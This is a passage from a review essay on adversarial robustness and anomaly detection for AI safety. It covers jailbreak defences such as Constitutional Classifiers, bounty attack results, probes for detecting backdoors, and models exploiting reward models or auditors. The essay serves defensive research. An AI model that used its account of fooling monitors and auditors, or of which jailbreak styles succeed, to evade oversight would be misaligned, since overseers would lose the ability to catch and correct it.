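Developers can instead change the training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies an agent that has to find cheese in a maze. On most training levels the cheese is in or near one corner, and a few levels place it elsewhere. The method looks for an agent that achieves

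min over agents of [ max over levels of (best possible score − agent's score) ]

The difference in the brackets is called regret. Suppose one level in a thousand has the cheese somewhere else, and an agent that always runs to the corner fails on it. The agent's average score falls by only 0.1%, so ordinary training barely corrects this behavior. But its regret on that level is maximal, so a method that selects levels with high regret will use that level much more often.

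The formula has the same nested form as adversarial training for images, with game levels in place of perturbations. In the experiments, regret-based methods made the revealing levels more common in training and reduced goal misgeneralization in some cases, while random selection led to low scores. However, these methods work only if the level generator produces some revealing levels. If every training level had the cheese in the same corner, no method could select a level that distinguishes the two goals.

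Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples are little evidence of how often it would happen by accident. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more systematic. It trained agents in more than 100 ways, tested each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and examined whether knowledge of the training could predict the behaviour. Such predictions would let developers find a dangerous goal before deployment, without relying on an alarm afterwards.

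### Mechanistic anomaly detection

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), led by Paul Christiano, proposed looking for anomalies in how a model reaches its output. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. Normally the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, but it might predict the same picture because a thief will tamper with the cameras. ARC wants a detector that can distinguish these two reasons.

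OOD detectors compare a new input with familiar inputs. ARC proposed explaining why a model produces its outputs on trusted examples, then checking whether the same explanation holds for a new input. Because this check depends on how the model handles the input, it can pass a strange input and flag an ordinary-looking one. ARC hoped it would catch a model that behaves well only while good behaviour serves a hidden aim, because the model's outputs would have a different cause once it started to deceive people. Operators could then shut the model down and retrain it, if they still had time.

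The method probably would not catch the CoinRun agent. That agent learned the wrong goal in training and runs to the right for the same reason in use, so its reasoning contains no anomaly.

ARC also acknowledged that it still lacked an adequate definition of an explanation. It suggested that researchers begin with backdoors, where someone trains a model to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears. A detector then has to recognise inputs on which the trigger, rather than the model's normal process, caused the output.

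The AI research group EleutherAI built a related test in 2023. It trained language models to answer correctly when a question began with "Alice" and to use an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob". Detectors did well in early results, but a detector could succeed just by noticing the name, without finding any difference in how the model answered.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made this test harder by using 16 names for each character. They trained detectors on easy questions with four of the truthful character's names, then tested them on hard questions with new names. Detection got worse on most tasks, which supports the suspicion that names had made the original test too easy.

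Most of their detectors came from ordinary research on outliers. One used Mahalanobis distance, and another compared how crowded the space is around a new point with how crowded it is around that point's neighbours. They applied these scores to the models' internal activations and to estimates of how much each part of the network affected the answer. The table gives the average AUROC over all detectors for five tasks.

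| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The best detectors were perfect or nearly perfect on arithmetic, but no detector worked on every task and model. Poor detection results for Llama on three other tasks mean little because the model had not learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name. It had learned to do so on the population and sentiment tasks, yet detection was close to chance on average. The population test was also flawed because the correct answers were almost all "true" on the easy questions and "false" on the hard ones. Sentiment is therefore the clearest failure, with the best detector reaching an AUROC of only about 0.74 for Llama and 0.76 for Mistral.

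Estimating the effect of each part of the network, which is closer to ARC's proposal, did not reliably help. For Llama, the score based on crowding had an average AUROC of 0.73 with these estimates and 0.76 with activations. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* likewise found no consistent advantage over simpler methods. It also found that standard techniques could easily detect adversarial images, but it did not test attacks designed to evade the detectors. Carlini and Wagner had used such attacks to defeat ten earlier detectors, so this result is only a first step.

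Nobody has yet produced the explanations that ARC's proposal calls for, so these tests do not refute it. Johnston and colleagues used simple statistical substitutes on small models with artificial quirks. They concluded that such detectors may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but need considerable improvement before anyone relies on them in high-stakes settings.

### Which mainstream methods helped

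Adversarial training was the most useful defence to carry over to these experiments. It made both KataGo and Redwood's classifier harder to attack, though it made neither secure. The general method of searching for failures and training on them did not depend on images or small perturbations. The narrower techniques that produced the best scores on image leaderboards played no direct part. None of the experiments used a certified radius or a fixed ε, and the Go attackers had no access to gradients.

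Adaptive attacks helped by showing that apparently successful defences were weak. Without a new attacker, the late-2023 version of KataGo would have looked immune to the ring attack. Mainstream gradient methods also contributed to Redwood's tool, which cut the time needed to fool the original classifier from 20 minutes to 13. Redwood did not test the tool's parts separately, so the gradients may have mattered less than the suggested words.

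Researchers borrowed OOD detection methods more directly, with less success. Confidence scores, Deep-SVDD and Mahalanobis distance needed little change to run on game agents and language models. They worked well on arithmetic but failed on the misplaced coin, where the agent's features did not represent the coin. To fix that, the detector would need different information, such as features from a model that had learned to represent the coin, rather than a better formula for the score.

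## What carried over to language models and their safeguards

Redwood used injuries in fan fiction as a harmless substitute for a catastrophe. From 2023, AI companies had a real catastrophe to prevent, because their language models were becoming good enough at chemistry and biology that they might help people without expert training make weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI both raised this risk in safety policies that year. The companies trained their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users kept finding jailbreaks, so resisting determined attackers became part of preventing catastrophic misuse.

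Many researchers already studied such attackers, but much of what they had built depended on a perturbation budget.

### Attackers without a perturbation budget

Researchers limited how much an attacker could change an image so that its true label would stay the same. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this limit has no meaningful equivalent for jailbreaks. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whatever prompt produced them, so researchers let the attacker write anything.

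Several older tools lose their purpose when there is no limit on how much an attacker can change the input. Randomized smoothing proves that no change within a set radius can alter an answer, but a jailbreak need not be close to any innocent prompt. Noise filters for photographs have no obvious use with language models either. Neither tool is part of Anthropic's main safeguard, as the company describes it.

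The concept of a worst case survived in a new form. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, concentrate on universal jailbreaks, single methods that get detailed answers to the vast majority of dangerous questions in a subject. A non-expert would need help with many steps and could not tell whether an answer was right. Suppose a process has ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a good answer for each. If the steps are independent and all ten are necessary, the chance of success is

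0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

or less than 1%. A universal jailbreak would bring it close to 100%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model to argue that their safeguards could greatly reduce the help a non-expert gets, though they call it illustrative. An attacker who fails at one step can try again or look elsewhere, so the real protection is probably weaker.

Adaptive evaluation carried over too, along with some of the people who had practised it. Anthropic described its system to the people it paid to attack it, so they could adapt their attacks to it. Tony Wang, who led the attack on KataGo, later worked on classifiers that stop jailbreaks, and FAR.AI has attacked versions of Anthropic's system. In 2018, Catherine Olsson proposed studying unrestricted adversarial examples with Carlini, Goodfellow, Christiano and others, and she later helped create the training data for Anthropic's classifiers. Carlini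 and Rando now work at Anthropic. The field still needed this experience, because later evaluations defeated many published defences for language models, as earlier ones had for image models.

### How Anthropic trains its classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are safeguards that use separate models to screen a language model's inputs and outputs. In the original design, one classifier reads the user's prompt and another reads the answer as the language model writes it. Anthropic had first tried training the language model itself on successful attacks, but what it learned did not reliably generalise, for example from ordinary text to computer code.

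The training starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is and isn't allowed. It permits explaining high-school chemistry but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model that has not learned to refuse writes questions and answers for each category. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic then use programs to translate and reword these examples and combine them with known jailbreak methods, and another model writes new attacks. They also add many harmless examples to limit false alarms. If a new danger appears, they can edit the list and generate more data.

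This is adversarial training in the general sense, since the classifiers learn from attacks, but the attacks come from language models and people rather than from gradients. It resembles Redwood's work with paraphrases and contractors, on a much larger scale.

The output classifier makes a new estimate after every token, a word or part of a word, of the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops. A system can't take back an interruption, so the later stages of training increasingly use the highest estimate so far:

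p_t = max(q₁, q₂, …, q_t)

where q_t is the estimate at token t. If the estimates are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2, the classifier's predictions count as 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8. Training therefore penalises a brief false alarm in a harmless answer even if the classifier changes its mind at the next token. Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then provides a learning signal.

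### Two tests in 2025

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions in different ways. For the first, they invited 405 people to look for universal jailbreaks and offered up to $15,000 for each report. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They tried to get answers to ten dangerous questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports contained a jailbreak that succeeded on all ten. However, this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so nobody could have used it in a product.

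The second version used smaller classifiers, more harmless training examples and new thresholds. It reduced the success rate from 86% to under 5% for attack methods that the team had left out of training. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals, although the increase was larger for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers increased the computation needed by 23.7%.

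These results are impressive, but neither test showed that a practical system could withstand adaptive attackers. People who could adjust their methods attacked only the version that refused too much. The team tested the usable version against attacks it had fixed in advance, and it had chosen the thresholds partly by how many attacks from its own collection they caught, which may have slightly inflated the result.

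### Stronger and cheaper versions in 2026

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) filled this gap in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They set the classifiers to refuse very little ordinary traffic and then paid people to attack them, this time with eight questions. An attack counted as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The last column gives compute use relative to the original two-classifier design.

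| System | Attack queries | Serious failures | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| A probe, then a classifier for suspicious cases | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

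At practical settings, four attacks got the original design to answer all eight questions, and finding one took 27 hours on average. One such attack worked on the second system, and it took 100 hours to find. The paid attackers found no universal jailbreak for the last two systems, but experts outside the programme found some for the third, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Most of the saving in the newest version comes from a linear probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers the language model has already calculated while writing. If h is the list of these numbers at a given token, the probe computes

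probability of harm = σ(w · h + b)

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ turns any number into a probability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model would take about 8 billion. The probe sent about 5.5% of ordinary traffic to a full classifier, and the system then combined the two scores. The combination did better than either alone because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

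The evidence that the newest system is cheaper to run is much stronger than the evidence that it is more robust. If it were no better than the original design, we would expect about 3.7 serious failures in 198,000 queries, with roughly a 12% chance of seeing one or none. If it were only as good as the third system, that chance would be about 48%. The questions, payments and guarded models also changed between tests. The size of the fall in refusals depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the original design refused only 0.073% of traffic at the settings they used for their own tests.

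Even so, Anthropic's latest system largely avoids one of the main drawbacks of adversarial training for images. Robust image classifiers made many more errors on ordinary photographs, whereas this system refuses about one ordinary request in 2,000. Successful attacks can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two attacks on the earlier design reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. But the wide gap between the two suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

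### Unfamiliar inputs in deployed monitoring

Google DeepMind also uses probes to catch people who ask its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that distribution shift was a central difficulty. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and training on long prompts cost over ten times as much.

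Probes can miss dangerous content in long prompts partly because they average scores across all tokens. Suppose a probe gives each suspicious token a score of +5 and every other token −1. If a 20-token prompt has ten suspicious tokens, the average is +2. If a 10,000-token prompt has ten, the average is about −0.99, although the dangerous content is the same. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed probes that use the highest scores instead of an average. These probes worked better on long prompts, but they also needed varied training data to handle other kinds of shift.

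They made the monitor perform better under distribution shift instead of adding an OOD detector. The probes check for signs of a known danger rather than for unfamiliar prompts.

The system uses a relative of Chow's rule, which had reading machines refuse to answer when they were unsure. It accepts the probe's verdict when the score falls below a low threshold or above a high one, and asks a language model to decide the cases in between. It consulted Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of prompts and made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. A combination of this kind cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash on every prompt.

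Anomaly detection has a smaller documented role. Sharma and colleagues suggest monitoring for new kinds of jailbreak as a possible addition to their system, citing the 2021 agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues. Companies keep some details of their monitoring secret, so they may use anomaly detectors they have not described. Still, the published systems give little evidence that OOD detection has become the general alarm safety researchers hoped for.

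### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training is the closest descendant of the standard method for images, which changes pixels by tiny amounts. A word can't be changed by a tiny amount, so latent adversarial training changes activations, the lists of numbers that represent text inside a language model.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, start with a dangerous request, a harmful answer and a refusal. For activations h, the attack looks for the change δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, that minimises

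L(θ, h + δ, harmful answer)

which makes the harmful answer as likely as possible. Training then adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise

L(θ, h + δ, refusal)

so that it refuses even with the altered activations. Mądry and colleagues' nested problem has the same structure, and Sheshadri and colleagues use the same PGD attack and the ℓ2 norm, with a separate budget at each of several layers. The budget therefore survived, but only as a training tool. It no longer describes what a real attacker may do.

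One version of the method also altered the numbers representing the input words. On Meta's Llama 3 8B, attacks that use a gradient search to find harmful prompts succeeded 19.7% of the time against the original model, 3.9% after ordinary refusal training and 0.9% after training with this version. When another language model wrote and refined the prompts, the rates were 8.9%, 14.3% and 3.3%, respectively. The model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On an older Llama model, the method needed over 700 times fewer passes through the network than a rival that generated attacks as text, and it did as well or better on all but one measure.

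The researchers could still jailbreak their model by hand, and most of their tests used established attacks. They also applied the method to backdoors and reported that it helped remove them without knowing the trigger. Removing backdoors is closer to the worry about hidden misbehaviour than any test of refusals is, though these backdoors had been planted deliberately. Sharma and colleagues discuss latent adversarial training as an alternative to their classifiers, but say it is unclear whether such methods alone could protect against universal jailbreaks as well as the classifiers do.

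### Whether research on language models is making progress

Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr are much less optimistic about the field as a whole. Their 2025 draft was titled *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, and they chose a blunter title for ICML 2026. They argue that the problems of attacking and defending language models are less clearly defined than the old ones, harder to solve, and harder to evaluate. They warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress.

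Nobody has a formula for "harmful". Wrong labels on photographs are easy to count, but someone has to judge whether a page of chemistry would help to make a weapon. Researchers usually give this job to another language model, which can be wrong and may itself be open to attack. As a practical substitute for a formula, Anthropic's tests use one language model to list the key facts in an unguarded model's answers and another to check how many of them the attacker obtained. This allows comparisons between systems, but the highest-scoring reports in the first test mainly exploited weaknesses in the scoring instead of getting past the classifiers. Harm is therefore hard to define, although a rough definition was good enough to guide improvements.

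The problems are harder to solve in language models, partly because gradients are less useful with text. For image classifiers, automated attacks found worse cases than people could, so developers could generate strong attacks during training. The best attacks on language models often come from people, and with no limit on the attacker, there is little hope of proving a model robust. Kramár and colleagues agree that the problems are hard and acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

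Given Anthropic's results, "not making any progress" is too strong a claim about the effort an attack requires, but a fair one about worst-case security. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they say that worst-case security has barely improved. The deployed results don't disprove that, since no system has a guarantee and experts beat one that had survived the paid attackers. But a defence that turns a quick search into days of skilled work is useful, particularly against non-experts. How useful depends on whether experts share what they find and how fast the company can repair the weakness.

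Anthropic's papers illustrate the third claim, about evaluation. The company left out some details for security, so outsiders can't rebuild the system and repeat the tests. Government institutes and other outside groups have attacked versions of it, but no benchmark like RobustBench tests rival companies' safeguards in the same way. Rando and colleagues accept that layers of safeguards protect users, but warn that secrecy can hide weaknesses.

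They also consider an argument that the new problem is easier, because an image classifier has to give the right label in every context, while a language model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether. They reply that people can express the same dangerous knowledge in many ways. Anthropic's success in a narrow area of chemistry, biology and nuclear science gives the argument some support, but that success may depend on the area. Kramár and colleagues note that requests for help with a cyberattack closely resemble requests from people defending their own systems, so a filter strict enough to stop the attacks may also block a lot of useful work.

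### The case for simpler research problems

Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, share much of this diagnosis but put more of the blame on what academics choose to study. They think researchers have too much incentive to break the newest commercial model or claim the best score. They want researchers to divide the problem into smaller, well-defined parts, work on open models, compare results on public leaderboards, and test each new defence against a broad set of documented attacks, not only the latest one. They also want reviewers to discourage attacks whose code is unavailable. Rando and colleagues similarly recommend formal sub-problems when the aim is scientific understanding, but also see value in demonstrating attacks on real systems.

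The history of image robustness supports both sides. Small perturbations were the kind of simple, measurable problem that Schwinn and colleagues recommend, and they allowed independent researchers to expose false claims. But they also kept the field working on a threat that few real attackers posed. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge this danger, noting that image defences with good scores often failed against simple changes outside the perturbation budget. A leaderboard of documented attacks would have another weakness unless it also accepted adaptive attacks, as RobustBench does.

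They also see a new advantage for defenders. Another model can check the text of a language model's answer for instructions for making a weapon, whereas an image classifier returns only a label, which gives a second program almost nothing to check. Constitutional Classifiers rely on this kind of checking. Anthropic's researchers began improving them in 2026 by studying how their own system failed under attack, and a leaderboard of open models might not have revealed the same weaknesses.

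## What researchers judge the work to be worth, and where they moved

Several safety researchers have rated the value of robustness work, mostly in essays and online discussions. The ratings are personal estimates, so the researchers' reasons are more informative than the numbers.

### Research that companies will pay for

In his 2020 essay, Critch scored ten research areas by how much they would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. Out-of-distribution robustness, by which he meant avoiding the risks of distribution shift in general, tied with preference learning for the lowest score, 1 out of 10. Interpretability and accountability each got 8. He did not score adversarial robustness or OOD detection separately.

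He scored the area's neglect at 5 for 2015 and 3 for 2020, and predicted 1 for 2030. By neglect he meant a lack of technical progress, not a lack of attention. He expected technology companies to pay for the research because they can't launch AI products that fail whenever conditions change.

Critch gave the area a low helpfulness score for two reasons. He expected progress mostly to let companies deploy AI sooner, and he thought researchers in the area seldom thought hard about society and human values, so they didn't see the consequences of what they were helping to build. He would have rated the area higher if it had paid more attention to how many AI systems and institutions interact. Tom Dietterich had tried to steer it towards that question with a paper on what makes human organisations robust, but the paper had only eight citations when Critch wrote.

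The first reason depends on how companies decide when to launch. One commenter on the essay thought Critch was assuming a fixed standard of reliability, and suggested that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. Suppose a product's reliability and speed both start at zero and improve by 1 point a year, and research raises the rate for reliability to 1.5 points. If the company launches as soon as reliability reaches 5, the research moves the launch from year 5 to about year 3.3, and the product is no more reliable at launch. If the company launches when reliability and speed add up to 10, the research moves the launch from year 5 to year 4, and reliability at launch is 6 instead of 5.

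Critch replied that reliability matters so much in these decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. He added that he was not telling people to avoid the research on the grounds that it speeds up AI. Neither side offered data. Anthropic's work on safeguard classifiers fits the commenter's model better, since the company balanced security against false refusals and extra computation.

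The same commenter thought another part of the essay was at odds with the low score. Critch had imagined people performing some risky operation a million times. To be 55% sure that none of them ends in catastrophe, the probability p that each one is safe has to satisfy

p¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.55

which gives p ≈ 99.99994%. A thousand safe trials in a controlled setting can't establish that, especially if the setting keeps changing. Critch called this a special case of the out-of-distribution problem, and it was the main reason he gave the area 4 out of 10 for educational value. The commenter replied that working out whether a property seen in testing will last is basically the goal of the research. A low score would make sense if that were the easy part of the problem or if the field had made no headway on it, but Critch had not argued for either.

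Rohin Shah, who later led the 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization, disagreed with the ranking for a different reason. He read Critch's essay as saying that commercial incentives would mostly take care of robustness and preference learning, while governing many AI systems at once would be much harder. Shah also thought the incentives were strong, and they were the main reason he put the risk of an existential alignment failure at only about 10% if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. But he was much more optimistic than Critch about ordinary governance, so he saw less reason to rank technical work below it. Their disagreement was largely about the size of other risks, and results from robustness research could do little to settle it.

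### Exploitable overseers

In 2023, FAR.AI treated robustness as much more central to alignment. It pointed out that most alignment proposals use helper models to train or check a main system. If the main system can exploit a helper's errors, the proposal can fail even if the rest is sound.

FAR.AI subjectively rated the risk highest for learned reward models and scalable oversight, where the helper's scores directly train the main system. The risk is lower when a system only copies human demonstrations, or when developers use a helper just to audit a finished model, since the audit gives the model no training signal. But a company is unlikely to discard an expensive model that fails one check. If it adjusts the training and tests again until the model passes, it starts selecting for models that fool the auditor.

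Language models already show a mild form of this problem. Reward models can give high scores to gibberish, so developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the original model and maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the two models' output probabilities are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty works as a soft version of ε. It discourages unusual outputs without forbidding them, which keeps the system closer to text that the reward model can evaluate.

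Other researchers argued that a reward model has to withstand only as much optimisation as developers apply before they update it with new human judgements. Developers can also use direct preference optimisation, a 2023 method that trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model to exploit. Neither answer fully covers proposals in which AI systems supervise work that people can't judge, because human corrections are least reliable on such work.

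FAR.AI was less worried about weaknesses in the main system. If the system is aligned, being exploitable doesn't necessarily make it dangerous, and if it is misaligned, people might use its weaknesses to stop it. But criminals or other AI systems could use the same weaknesses.

FAR.AI knew of no machine learning system doing a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack, but it noted that cryptography had a similar record for decades. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken by 1999, largely because its keys were too short, but its 2001 successor is still considered secure in practice. A long run of failed defences doesn't prove that a good one is impossible. However, cryptographers did not have to defend a system that learned its behaviour from examples, so machine learning may not make the same progress.

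To get better evidence, FAR.AI wanted researchers to compare how quickly robustness and ordinary capability improve as models grow. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of ordinary inputs and 50% of attacked ones, and each tenfold increase in computing power halves the ordinary error rate but cuts the attacked one by only a tenth. After three such increases, the rates are about 1.3% and 36%. The model then looks very reliable in normal use, but attacks multiply its error rate by about 29, up from 5. FAR.AI studied this question in language models in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024). One concern in the paper was that attackers could exploit assistants with access to people's email and files.

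Even so, FAR.AI did not urge safety researchers to join the mainstream field, because it considered adversarial robustness heavily studied and only low to medium in tractability. It preferred "fault-tolerant" alignment, which accepts that some models will be exploitable and limits the damage, much as computer security experts restrict what a program may do in case it has a bug. For example, developers could stop the main system from querying its auditors, or use several different kinds of helper. If three helpers each miss 10% of dangerous behaviour independently, only 0.1% gets past all three. But adversarial examples often transfer between models, and if all three helpers miss the same behaviour, 10% still gets through.

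### Effects on capability

In a 2022 post, Hendrycks and Woodside rated research areas on a three-point scale. They gave both adversarial robustness and anomaly detection the top score for importance and a 2 for tractability. For neglect, they gave anomaly detection a 2 and adversarial robustness only a 1. They noted that the most cited paper on anomaly detection had just over 1,000 citations, while one on adversarial robustness had over 10,000.

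They placed the two problems in a formula from risk analysis:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Robustness reduces vulnerability, and detection reduces exposure by letting people act before a problem grows. If a better monitor halves the time people are exposed to a malfunctioning system, the risk under the formula also halves, even though the system itself is no safer. One criticism they listed is that by the time a detector flags a rogue system, nobody may be able to stop it. Another is that two intelligent systems might collude, in which case the one being judged would not need to fool its judge.

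They also thought it was an advantage that robustness had little to do with general capability. Better models did not become much more robust by default, so the problem needed separate work, and methods for defending image classifiers did not make AI more powerful. Ren and colleagues later found that robustness to gradient attacks on photographs also had little to do with general capability.

Alex Ray, who had co-written OpenAI's Safety Gym benchmark, saw adversarial training as "foremost a capabilities booster", because finding a model's errors and training on them makes the model better. He feared that this would remove the visible problems and leave the hidden ones. He also doubted that it reduced the total number of weaknesses, because training against one attack often gives little protection against another and, he conjectured, the trained network has adversarial examples that it did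 not have at the start.

Whether adversarial training improves capability depends on the kind of adversarial example. The evidence is against Ray for small changes to photographs, since the models Bunzel compared lost accuracy on ordinary images. Ray has a better case for text that people write to fool a language model, since Hendrycks and Woodside themselves said that such examples seem to improve general ability.

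A lack of capability gains does not answer Critch either. A defence that makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary photographs can still make a product saleable, if attacks had put customers off. Such a defence would pass the test that Hendrycks and Woodside used and still bring deployment forward.

Ray was harshest about conference posters on attacks within a perturbation budget. He remembered whole rooms of posters on which researchers claimed to help with safety, alignment or generalisation, and wrote that "basically all of them were basically wrong". This is one person's recollection, and it is easier to accept as a judgement that the claims were overstated than as proof that the work was useless. Ray thought that some version of adversarial training had a place among many other tools.

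### Catastrophic misuse

Most of these arguments concern AI systems that exploit other AI systems. In late 2023, Aidan O'Gara argued for robustness because of human attackers. He said that AI could help people cause a catastrophe, and that the models of the time did not reliably refuse such requests. In his view, a decade of research suggested that the problem would not go away without further work, but progress was possible if researchers studied more realistic attacks on language models.

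Two of his examples show why a single attack is a poor test of a model. An attack that added computer-generated text to requests worked 46.9% of the time on GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude 2. Another, which got models to adopt a persona, worked 42.5% of the time on GPT-4 and 61.0% on Claude 2. Anyone who had seen only the first result would have thought Claude 2 far safer than GPT-4.

O'Gara explicitly assumed that companies would keep the most dangerous models on their own servers and that malicious users could send requests to those models. The first assumption was necessary because anyone who can download a model can retrain it to drop its refusals.

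Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed with most of the post but thought companies could prevent misuse without making their models very robust. They could remove dangerous biology from the training data and offer a separate model to customers who needed it, with identity checks, higher prices and close monitoring. He assumed an amateur trying to make a biological weapon would need hundreds or thousands of answers, which would give the company many chances to notice.

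Suppose monitoring catches each dangerous request with a probability of only 2%. If the chances are independent and the attacker needs 300 answers, the probability of getting them all undetected is

0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002

If ten answers are enough, the chance of going undetected is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. Greenblatt acknowledged that his conclusion might change if a few very good answers could do most of the damage. The independence assumption matters just as much, because a trick that hides one request from the monitor may hide all 300. In that case, the monitor itself has to be robust.

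He also questioned whether misuse should be a priority for people trying to do the most good. He thought large-scale cyberattacks and propaganda would probably need so many requests that society would notice and restrict access before the worst damage occurred. For biological weapons, he suspected that laboratory work would remain an obstacle, though he acknowledged people with more expertise were more worried. Companies also had their own reason to prevent misuse, because a disaster would hurt their business.

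Another commenter agreed that several layers of protection were the best answer in the short term but thought they might not be enough later. Filtering training data withholds what people already know, so it may not stop a model that is better than human experts at, say, finding toxic substances.

O'Gara replied that he had not meant to call robustness the best choice for any particular person. He expected AI safety to grow to perhaps 10,000 researchers by the end of the decade, and worried that interpretability and scalable oversight could not absorb them all. He thought robustness should make up no more than 5% or 10% of what safety-focused researchers produced. Much of Greenblatt's criticism is compatible with this modest claim.

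Anthropic's safeguard classifiers have since supported parts of both positions. They are closer to Greenblatt's approach because they don't rely on the language model to refuse, but Anthropic still needed methods from robustness research to train and test them.

### Carlini's advice to alignment researchers

In his 2024 talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini described himself as a computer security person who was probably among the least knowledgeable in the room about alignment. He said his field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem, making models resist adversarial examples. He told his listeners "you're going to lose" if solving their problem requires a model that resists every adversarial example, and advised them to choose a different problem.

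He still wanted them to think about attackers, even if they were only worried about accidents. If someone trying hard to make a model deceive its users can't do it, the model is unlikely to start deceiving them by chance. The argument is sound if the attacker really can't succeed, but testers only learn that the attacks they tried have failed.

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI asked whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini thought it might. A large image can have a million numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible images has about 2.4 million digits. The number of possible 1,000-token prompts, with each token chosen from 100,000, has about 5,000 digits, which is far smaller but still far too many prompts to check. He was more bothered that nobody would know whether a defence for text had worked. He could test a defence for images in two days, but he didn't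 think anyone could do the same for a language model.

Developers who train a system against a learned judge can't easily follow his advice, because training already rewards the system for exploiting the judge's errors. They can limit the harm when the judge fails, as FAR.AI proposed, but they can't always choose a different problem.

### A 2025 survey of experts

The most systematic ratings come from *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), which asked where new money for technical work on AI reliability and security would do most good. It invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part. Respondents chose the topics they knew from a list of 105 and rated each from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. Importance meant whether solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing over 100 people or causing over $10 billion in damage. Tractability meant whether an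 extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Each topic's "promise" was the product of its two average ratings.

| Topic | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 4 |
| Uncertainty quantification | 3.75 | 3.75 | 14.06 | 35 |
| Adversarial training for more robust alignment | 3.80 | 3.60 | 13.68 | 42 |
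| Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 | 51 |
| Adversarial robustness to perturbations | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 | 65 |

The low rank for perturbations fits the criticism from Ray and others, but only four people rated the topic. If one importance rating and one tractability rating had each been two points higher, its promise score would have been about 13.1 and it would have ranked 44th instead of 65th. Uncertainty quantification and jailbreak defence also had only four raters each, and agent monitoring had only nine. O'Brien and colleagues describe their results as directional.

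Different people rated different topics, so part of any gap in scores may arise because enthusiasts for one topic score more generously than specialists in another. The list leaned towards language models, and adversarial robustness in vision systems received too few ratings to rank. No topic on the list has OOD detection in its name, though uncertainty quantification is closely related.

The survey questions also concern future spending. A topic can score badly because earlier research has already produced most of the findings that $10 million could fund, or because the remaining problem is too hard. The survey therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the previous decade's papers were worth writing.

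### Careers

A subfield can help with safety through the people it trains as well as through its results. Hendrycks and Woodside listed community building among the reasons to support adversarial robustness, and O'Gara hoped it would draw more people into safety. Several well-known robustness researchers did take up safety posts:

- Carlini, who broke many of the published defences, now works at Anthropic.
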